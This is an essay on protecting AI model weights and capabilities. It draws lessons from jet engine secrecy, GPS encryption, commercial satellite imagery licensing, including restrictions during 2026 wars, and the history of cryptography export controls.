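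Encryption mainly protects military users from false signals. The public code has a published pattern, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate a satellite and mislead a receiver about its position, but an enemy would need the key to generate a convincing encrypted signal. Satellites launched since 2005 also transmit a newer military signal, the M-code, which resists jamming better. Most of its power is outside the part of the band that the main public signal uses, so American forces can jam the public signal in a war zone and still navigate.

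Civilians got some benefit even from the encrypted code. In the 1990s, surveyors wanted to measure the atmosphere's delay but had no key to the precise code. The satellites broadcast the same encrypted pattern on both frequencies, so makers of surveying equipment built receivers that compared the two signals. Surveyors could then work out the delay from the difference in arrival times, without decrypting the code or learning the key.

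### How far each case resembles a served model

The sealed core is the closer match for secret weights behind a public service. Snecma could work with the core through a few defined connections without learning what was inside, and airline passengers benefited without any access to the engine. Much like a cloud company hosting someone else's model, Snecma had the secret part in its building but could not open it. GE could protect that part with a lock and its own staff because a factory assembles engines one at a time. A company that serves a model from thousands of machines would need many more locks, or chips that do the same job.

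The comparison is least reassuring about theft. Someone who stole an engine core would have one engine and would still have to learn to make the blades, whereas someone who copied a model's weights could use and duplicate the model without learning how to train it. GE could therefore let customers take complete engines home after a few years and still keep most of its advantage, but an AI company could not keep its advantage if it released its weights.

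Thrust also reveals much less than a model's answers do. An engineer can measure an engine's thrust for years without learning how GE cast the turbine blades. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, works even if the existing model's weights never leak.

Model weights lose their value much sooner than jet engine secrets. Turbine technology from the early 1970s was still useful to China decades later, but a rival may match today's best AI model within months. The weights might therefore need to stay sealed for only a year or two, though a thief could copy them in an afternoon.

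GPS with Selective Availability is more like a public model whose answers the provider has deliberately made worse. GPS users cancelled the error by checking the signal independently against a surveyed point. A rival that collects a model's answers to programming or mathematics questions can similarly run the programs or check the results, then discard the wrong answers. It would have more trouble with legal advice or military analysis, where it has no such independent check. Deliberate errors might therefore protect those abilities better, but honest customers would have just as much trouble spotting the errors.

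An AI provider has an advantage over the operators of GPS because it answers each customer separately. GPS satellites broadcast the same signal to everyone, and their operators can't tell who is receiving it. An AI provider can ban suspected copiers or alter only their answers, and a correction that worked for one account might not work for another.

GPS is easier than an AI model to scale and to secure again after a leak. A billion more people can use the same satellites without anyone making another copy of the military keys, whereas a model needs more copies of its weights as its audience grows. If an enemy captures a military receiver, the operators can change the keys, which makes the captured ones useless. A company can change its passwords and encryption keys after a theft, but this doesn't affect the thief's copy of the weights.

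The government also had more authority over both older technologies than it has over a commercial model, because it had paid for the F101's core and owned the GPS satellites. Even so, it could not make GE pay a higher royalty, and it turned off the error it had added to the GPS signal when American troops needed commercial receivers. The GPS problem could easily recur with AI, since the military now relies on commercial models too. Before ordering companies to weaken their public models, officials would have to make sure that their own staff and contractors were not using them.

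## Commercial satellite imagery

During the Cold War, reconnaissance satellites were among the US government's most closely guarded secrets. The government later tried to control how sharp commercial satellite pictures could be, which places they could show and when companies could sell them. It dropped or loosened most of these limits when foreign companies began to sell similar pictures. Companies now sell satellite pictures to newspapers, farmers and foreign armies.

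### From spy satellites to licensed companies

The first American spy satellites, called Corona, began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960. The government did not admit the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs such satellites, until 1992. From 1972 anyone could buy pictures from Landsat, a government science satellite, but they were too coarse to show a house. In 1986 a French satellite, SPOT, began supplying much sharper pictures.

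The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let the secretary of commerce license private imaging satellites. A company needs a license to operate one and must run it in a way that protects national security. The government has no such power over privately trained AI models.

Presidential Decision Directive 23, which President Clinton signed in March 1994, set the terms for the commercial imagery industry. The White House fact sheet on the directive, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, called the government's own satellites some of its most valuable security assets, but noted that other nations were building satellites or trying to buy the data. According to The IT Law Wiki, the directive was meant to use this foreign demand to keep the American satellite industry strong. It was better for foreigners who would get images anyway to buy them from companies that Washington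 could regulate.

The directive was stricter about selling whole satellites abroad. In the part of the fact sheet that SpaceNews reproduced, the possible conditions include limits on resolution, geographic coverage, delivery speed and how the customer processes the data.

### What resolution measures

A digital photograph is made of small squares called pixels. A satellite picture's resolution is usually the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. Halving that width puts four times as many pixels on the same object.

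The table assumes a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide. The examples in the last column come from the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which US analysts use to grade pictures by the tasks they can be used for. The grades match pixel width only approximately, because haze, shadows and the camera's angle also affect them.

| Width of one pixel | Pixels covering a car | What an analyst can typically do |
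|---|---|---|
| 10 m | less than 1 | Tell runways from taxiways at a large airfield |
| 1 m | 8 | Tell different types of railroad car apart |
| 50 cm | 32 | Tell a sedan from a station wagon |
| 30 cm | 90 | Pick out individual railroad ties |

The satellite company BlackSky advertises that its 35-centimeter-resolution images show people and their shadows, according to TechSpot's *BlackSky captures high-quality photos of Earth*. At that resolution, a person seen from above fills only one or two pixels, too few for anyone to recognize a face.

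The value of satellite imagery also depends on how often satellites photograph the same place, which resolution doesn't measure. The National (2026) reports that Planet Labs, a Californian company, can photograph all the world's land every day with about 200 satellites. A series of fairly coarse pictures may reveal an army's movements better than one sharp picture taken a month ago.

### How the resolution limits loosened

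Each license set a limit on resolution. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to sell 1-meter pictures, went into orbit in 1999. In late 2000 the government licensed a 50-centimeter system, but the company had to wait 24 hours before delivering its sharpest pictures.

From 2008, the satellite GeoEye-1 took pictures at a resolution of 41 centimeters. The US government could get them at full resolution, but its operator had to coarsen them to 50 centimeters for most other customers. This split release worked well because coarsening averages neighboring pixels and permanently removes detail, so customers could not recover the original from the 50-centimeter picture.

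The industry complained that the limit helped foreign competitors, and in 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to allow sales of images with resolution as fine as 25 centimeters. Companies began selling 30-centimeter images the next year.

The government's secret satellites remained more capable than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and independent analysts concluded that it came from a spy satellite with a resolution of about 10 centimeters or better. The government had let a large public market grow while keeping its own advantage, partly because it paid for a separate and much more expensive set of satellites.

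### A special limit for Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which bars the government from licensing American companies to collect or sell pictures of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that issues the licenses, had to determine how sharp the pictures sold by foreign companies were. It set the limit at a resolution of 2 meters and applied it to the Palestinian territories as well.

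By 2012 the European company Airbus was selling pictures from its Pléiades satellites at a resolution of 50 centimeters. NOAA kept the limit at 2 meters until 2020, then changed it to 40 centimeters. For eight years, American companies had to sell blurred pictures of places that European pictures showed clearly. Archaeologists at Oxford, who needed sharp pictures to study sites in the region, were among those who pressed NOAA to update the limit.

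The law had tied the limit to foreign supply from the start, but it did not make NOAA check that supply on a schedule.

### Shutter control and the purchase of 2001

Shutter control is the government's power to make a licensed company stop photographing an area, or stop selling pictures of it, for a limited time. Under the 1994 directive, the secretary of commerce could order this when the secretary of defense or state judged that national security or foreign policy required it. The government is not publicly known to have issued a formal order, even during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

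When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, it bought exclusive rights to Ikonos satellite pictures of the country instead of issuing a shutter-control order. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, part of the Defense Department, paid about $1.9 million a month for two months. The purchase avoided a court case with news organizations, which might have argued that an order violated the First Amendment.

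The Afghan pictures were cheap because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite then selling 1-meter images, so one contract took all of them off the market. A government that wanted to do the same with AI models would have to pay several companies. Replacing Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter rate, would cost almost $6 billion a month, about 3,000 times the price of the Afghan pictures.

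### The licensing rule of 2020

In 2020 the Commerce Department tied its restrictions to what buyers could get elsewhere. The new rule sorts each satellite system into one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** foreign sources outside US licensing already offer substantially the same data. These systems have only the basic license conditions.
- **Tier 2:** only other US-licensed companies offer substantially the same data. The government can also use shutter control.
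- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers such data. The government can use shutter control and add temporary conditions, which last one year and can run for three at most.

A satellite system moves to a lower tier when competitors can match it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* says the rule also removes most operating restrictions, including limits on resolution, and bars the department from adding conditions to a license after issuing it. A company can therefore plan a satellite without worrying that officials will tighten the restrictions after launch.

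In 2023 NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licenses. Many of these conditions applied to radar satellites, which can take images through clouds and at night. Umbra, an American company, could then sell radar images at 16-centimeter resolution, up from the previous limit of 25 centimeters.

The rule removes shutter control in Tier 1, where that control would do the least good because a customer could buy the same picture abroad. Shutter control could still help there if an enemy couldn't get the foreign picture as quickly, or if a friendly foreign supplier agreed to withhold it too.

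### Restrictions during the wars of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a US government portal that supplies commercial satellite images, then restored it within about a week. The government had bought the images and could choose whom to share them with, so it didn't need control over the satellites.

The restrictions were much wider after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Planet first delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours, according to The Wire (2026), and then by 14 days. On April 4 it told customers that it would withhold the pictures indefinitely at the government's request, as Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet would make exceptions case by case for urgent needs or the public interest.

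| Date in 2026 | Who restricted pictures | Restriction | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Planet | Delay of 96 hours, then 14 days | Planet, by its own account |
| By early April | Vantor, formerly Maxar | Limits on who could order or buy pictures of some areas | Vantor, by its own account |
| April 4 | Planet | Indefinite withholding, starting with pictures from March 9 | US government |
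| July 13 | European Union | 24-hour delay for part of the Gulf of Oman | US government |

Planet said in an email quoted by The Free Press Journal that the government had asked all suppliers to act "voluntarily", but Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. A request was faster than a formal order and gave the companies no decision to challenge in court. The government may also have lacked the power to issue a formal order to the suppliers in Tier 1.

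SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring access. The United States resumed its attacks on July 7. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a *New York Times* report that restrictions covered large parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces were not officially stationed.

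The European restriction was much narrower. It applied to free pictures from the EU's Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites, and the coordinates in the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) enclose about 100,000 square kilometers of sea. A warship moving at 20 knots covers about 890 kilometers in 24 hours, so a day-old picture is little help in aiming at it. The same delay would do little to protect an air base. The EU took seven weeks to approve the request, which is far too long for a surprise operation.

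### Whether foreign suppliers filled the gap

Iran probably had other sources of imagery. China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force* cites a *Financial Times* report that a Chinese company sold Iran an imaging satellite in 2024 and that Iran used it to photograph targets across the Middle East. A September headline from SatNews, *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026), identified Russia as another supplier.

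MizarVision, a Chinese company, also posted pictures of American forces. It owns no satellites and does not disclose its sources, according to FlightGlobal. Altair (2026) considers Western companies and China's Jilin-1 network, which has more than 100 satellites, possible sources. Planet told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) it had checked that the pictures did not come from its satellites. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* found no confirmed evidence that Iran used the pictures to guide attacks, although Iran later hit several of the places they showed.

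Journalists had a harder time replacing the imagery they had lost. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged buildings and other items at 15 American bases in the Gulf. The newspaper worked from 128 pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. At Sentinel-2's 10-meter resolution, reporters could confirm that a large building had burned, but not which aircraft stood beside it.

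Satellite pictures had also helped reporters investigate a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 175 people, most of them children. The reporters concluded that an American missile was probably responsible, and a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Abdel-Ghani reports that early pictures showed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The restrictions may have protected soldiers, but they also hid facts that embarrassed the government, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose mattered more.

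The restrictions also gave foreign customers a reason to leave American suppliers. Kelevitch describes Gulf states turning to other sources, though the United Arab Emirates' five radar satellites still depend on a Finnish partner. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the Commerce Department's space office, said China could easily supply pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

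### The government as a customer

The government could rely on requests partly because the satellite companies needed its business. A 2003 policy replaced the 1994 directive and encouraged agencies to buy commercial pictures. Internet News' *Private Satellite Imaging For the Public Sector* quotes the policy's prediction that commercial satellites might replace some government ones. In 2010 the government signed ten-year contracts worth up to $7.3 billion with two companies, DigitalGlobe and GeoEye. When the government moved to cut GeoEye's funding two years later, GeoEye agreed to merge with DigitalGlobe.

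NEWSru.co.il still describes the US government as the companies' main customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Such a plan could use contracts to impose conditions that the 2020 rule does not allow officials to add to licenses.

AI companies depend on the government much less than satellite imagery companies do. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing because most of its revenue comes from businesses. An AI company would therefore be less likely to comply with a request to withhold a model unless officials could also threaten to stop its sale.

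### Whether abilities can have a resolution

Regulators can calculate a satellite's resolution before launch from its altitude and camera design. They can check it after launch by having the satellite photograph a pattern painted on the ground. Software can sharpen the images somewhat, but it can't give a 1-meter camera 10-centimeter resolution. Shutter control is equally precise, because a map can show exactly where the restricted area ends.

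An AI model has no single measure of capability comparable to an image's resolution. It may be excellent at programming and mediocre at chemistry, and officials can test it only after training. Its score may rise later if a user gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem. Limits on its answers are also easier to undo. Coarsening a photograph removes the detail, but filtering a model's answers leaves the ability in its weights, so users can keep looking for a way around the filter.

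The interpretability scale is a more useful example for regulators than resolution alone, because it grades pictures by what an analyst can do with them. Officials could grade an AI model's hacking ability in a similar way, from recognizing a known software flaw to finding a new one and writing a program that exploits it. Each subject would need its own scale, and testers would have to repeat the tests when new tools appeared. The secret cyber tests the government now uses for early review could be a starting point.

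With such scales, officials could copy the tiers of the 2020 rule. They would leave an ability unrestricted if a foreign model already had it, and temporarily restrict an ability that no foreign model had. Such a rule would have required them to test foreign models before the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's later tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code.

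Officials would have to update restrictions on AI models much faster, though. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, so many restrictions would become pointless within a year. If officials took as long as NOAA did with imagery of Israel, they would still be restricting abilities that had been available abroad for many generations of models.

Foreign supply would also be a less independent test of whether to lift restrictions on AI than on satellite imagery. A foreign rival can use an American model's answers to train its own, whereas buying sharp photographs does not teach a company to build a better camera. Selling the model could therefore help create the foreign equivalent that officials would later cite as a reason to lift the restrictions.

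## Cryptography's move from state secret to common product

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, became a business while the US government was still trying to keep it secret. Commercial satellite companies, by contrast, worked under government licenses from the start. Until the 1970s, armies and spy agencies did nearly all advanced work on codes. By 2000, American companies could sell web browsers abroad with codes that no known computer could break by trying every key.

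A cipher is a method for scrambling a message, and a key is a secret number that controls the scrambling. In a traditional cipher, the sender and the recipient need the same key.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect the messages its cash machines sent. IBM supplied a cipher called Lucifer, according to a declassified history by the NSA, the agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked companies to propose a standard cipher for unclassified government data. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* explains that the cipher's security had to depend only on the secrecy of the key, because the bureau would publish everything else. A modified Lucifer became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

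The NSA's staff disagreed about whether to help IBM. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the phone calls of the US government and defense companies. The agency decided to help IBM remove any shortcuts for breaking the cipher, while pressing for a shorter key that an attacker with very expensive equipment might find by trial and error. IBM's key was 64 bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1), the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56.

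Critics suspected that the NSA had also built in a secret way to read messages, because IBM had changed the cipher's central tables and would not fully explain why. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design. NIST later concluded that the changes had strengthened DES against attacks the public did not yet know about. The critics were right, however, that faster computers would make a 56-bit key too short.

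### A secret discovery that outsiders repeated

With traditional ciphers, the two sides must secretly exchange a key before they can talk. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, found a way around this after reading a wartime report on telephone security. In the report's scheme, the recipient added noise to the line and later subtracted it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realizing that two people might not need a shared secret if the recipient took part in the scrambling. He proved in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found others.

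One of Williamson's methods works like this, with tiny numbers in place of the huge ones that real systems use:

1. Two people openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11.
2. The first person secretly chooses 3 and raises 2 to that power, which gives 8. Dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 8, which the first person sends.
3. The second person secretly chooses 4 and raises 2 to that power, which gives 16. Dividing by 11 leaves 5, which the second person sends.
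4. The first person raises 5 to the power 3, which gives 125. The second raises 8 to the power 4, which gives 4,096. Both divide by 11, and both get a remainder of 4.

They now share the number 4 as a key, although neither of them sent it. An eavesdropper could easily work out the secret choices with numbers this small, but no one knows a practical way to do so with an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

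GCHQ kept these discoveries secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea, now called public-key cryptography. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The NSA still regarded the technique as secret. It had reviewed the grant application for the MIT research, but the wording was so general that the agency's staff did not notice the threat.

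Britain did not officially disclose its earlier work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Secrecy had kept Cocks's method from the public for a little over three years, and for the next 20 it mainly concealed that GCHQ had been first.

### Attempts to stop publication

According to the NSA's history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a society of electrical engineers that papers at its upcoming conference might break arms export rules. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' support if there was legal trouble (Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National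 Security Implications*).

In 1978 the government used secrecy orders on patent applications, including one for an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, and one for an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and other engineers in Seattle wanted to sell. The NSA's experts disagreed about the scrambler. A declassified NSA paper, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that two NSA directorates opposed secrecy. A senior official pointed out that similar techniques were already public. But Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order.

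Both inventors protested, and the press reported the cases widely. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The orders drew far more attention to the inventions than ordinary patents would have.

Inman then tried to get a new law. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison sentences for violations. The bill did not advance, because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade.

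Persuasion worked better. A group of academics and an NSA lawyer proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, which it resolved with the authors. Davida opposed the system because it might become compulsory, while the NSA worried that a voluntary system might miss a paper with a major breakthrough.

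Wallerstein warned that this system might not suit other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. AI research now involves far more people, many of them outside the United States.

### What a longer key does

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one by one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The table shows the average time needed to find a key of each length at 92 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine that a nonprofit built in 1998. The average is the time it takes to try half the possible keys.

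| Key length | Where it comes from | Possible keys | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual limit for exported software in the mid-1990s | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 281 trillion | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 72,000 trillion | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's key before the compromise | 18 million trillion | 3 years |
| 128 bits | Strong browsers sold in the United States | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 59 million trillion years |

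The export limit did not make software cheaper or faster. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) wrote that encrypting with a 128-bit key usually takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. They calculated that a $400 circuit board could find a 40-bit key in five hours, at eight cents per key, and that a company that spent $300,000 on special chips could find a DES key in three hours.

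Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay safe for 20 years. The longer keys were needed because they assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, or about 13 or 14 times in 20 years, and each doubling cancels the protection of one bit.

### Public code-breaking from 1995 to 1998

In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted by Netscape's web browser. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, according to the announcement on the security mailing list Bugtraq. Later that month, a group of volunteers solved a second challenge in less than 32 hours.

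DES lasted longer. In 1997 a large network of computers took about five months to find a DES key, and by early 1998 the record was 39 days. Officials still maintained that breaking a single DES message would take months or a multimillion-dollar network of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine to test this claim, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (1998). The machine cost less than $250,000. On July 15, 1998, it found a key after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of the possibilities.

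These demonstrations showed that a determined student could read messages encrypted with 40-bit export software, and that a medium-sized company could read those encrypted with DES. The searchers simply tried keys, so their success did not reveal any flaw in the design of DES. The demonstrations also did not show what the NSA could do, but an agency with a much larger budget could presumably have built such a machine years earlier.

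### A classified cipher in a public product

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different compromise, the Clipper chip. Telephones with the chip would encrypt calls using an 80-bit key, much stronger than DES. But the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen.

Clipper is a close precedent for selling a classified model to the public. Its cipher, Skipjack, was classified, and the government planned to sell it inside sealed chips meant to resist tampering. No genuine copy of Skipjack is known to have leaked before the government published it in 1998. This is only weak evidence that sealed chips can keep a cipher secret, because so few people bought them that attackers had little reason to open one.

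Clipper failed because customers did not want it. Foreign buyers had no reason to trust a phone whose keys the US government held, and Americans could get encryption without this drawback. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1994 Matt Blaze, one of the experts who later wrote about key lengths, found a way to use Clipper's encryption without letting the government recover the key. Outside experts could not freely examine the whole system before it went on sale.

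### Online shopping and the end of the export limits

Export rules led Netscape to offer two browsers, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Many Americans used the 40-bit version too, because it was easier to get. It resembled the weaker public versions of AI models, except that customers could see exactly how much weaker it was.

The weak version became a bigger problem as people began to shop and bank online. A shop in California needed secure connections with customers in Germany, and a German software company could offer them full-strength encryption. Foreign supply was already large. The NSA's history cites a March 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries.

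Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, also challenged the rules in court. He sued in 1995 because the government required a license to publish an encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled that the program's source code was speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could hear the case. The government changed its rules before they did, so the case left no binding precedent.

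The government had loosened the limits in stages. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the arms export list to the Commerce Department's rules, and in 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products more freely. In January 2000 it allowed them to sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the lawsuit, because software companies had strong support in Congress and the economy increasingly depended on secure payments.

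The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in American software, perhaps by several years, and this may have helped the NSA read foreign messages. But programmers never removed support for the weak "export-strength" keys that the controls had required, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using them.

### Why the method could be public

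NIST's requirement for DES followed a rule from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the equipment. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

A company that follows this rule can sell its cipher to millions of people, including its enemies. Each customer has a different key, so breaking into one customer's computer does not expose the others. A 128-bit key fills only 16 bytes, and a computer can make a new one in a fraction of a second. If someone steals a key, its owner can replace it to protect future messages, though the thief can still read messages encrypted with the old key.

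Publishing the method also lets outsiders find mistakes. NIST describes secret ciphers in digital cellphones and video disc players that leaked or that engineers worked out from the products. These ciphers turned out to be weak after they were in wide use. When NIST chose a successor to DES, it invited public proposals and received 21. The winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), came from two Belgian researchers. In 2003 the US government approved this public cipher for classified information, including Top Secret data if the key was long enough.

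### What the NSA still keeps secret

The NSA still has its own secret ciphers for some of the government's most sensitive communications. It gives "Type 1" certification to equipment that protects classified information with NSA-approved ciphers. Certification typically takes years and costs millions of dollars, according to a supplier's article in Military Embedded Systems.

For most new needs, the NSA now considers ordinary commercial products first, under a program called Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC). An agency encrypts its data twice, using two independent products from an approved list. Suppose each product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that a spy can use. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is 1 in a million. If both products contain the same faulty software, the second layer may add no protection, so the NSA looks for differences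 between them. The NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* says agencies can have such a system working in months, not years.

Two layers of encryption can make a laptop full of classified files count as unclassified while it is switched off. The government can protect secret data with products that anyone may study because it keeps only the data and the keys secret.

### Whether weights can work like a key

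Some of this would carry over to AI. A developer can publish the design of the security system around a model and keep only its encryption keys secret. It could also encrypt the weights twice and store them on ordinary disks, much as the government stores classified files. But as with confidential computing, the weights have to be decrypted inside the chips whenever the model runs, and a public service runs it all day.

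The weights are also a poor substitute for a key. The trillion-weight file in the earlier example is 62.5 billion times the size of a 128-bit key, which makes it slower to steal but far more expensive to replace. Unlike a captured GPS key, stolen weights keep working after their owner replaces them.

Publishing methods is also riskier for AI developers than for cryptographers. Knowing how AES works doesn't help anyone find another person's key, but a rival who learns how a company trained its model can build a similar one. A government would have a better reason to classify AI training methods than ciphers, but GCHQ's experience suggests that outsiders may discover the methods for themselves.

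Model weights are more like the text of a coded message than its key. Once a spy has read the text, changing the key does not make it secret again. A customer's login is the closest thing AI has to a replaceable key. The provider can cancel it in seconds, but this protects the model only while the weights stay on machines the provider controls.
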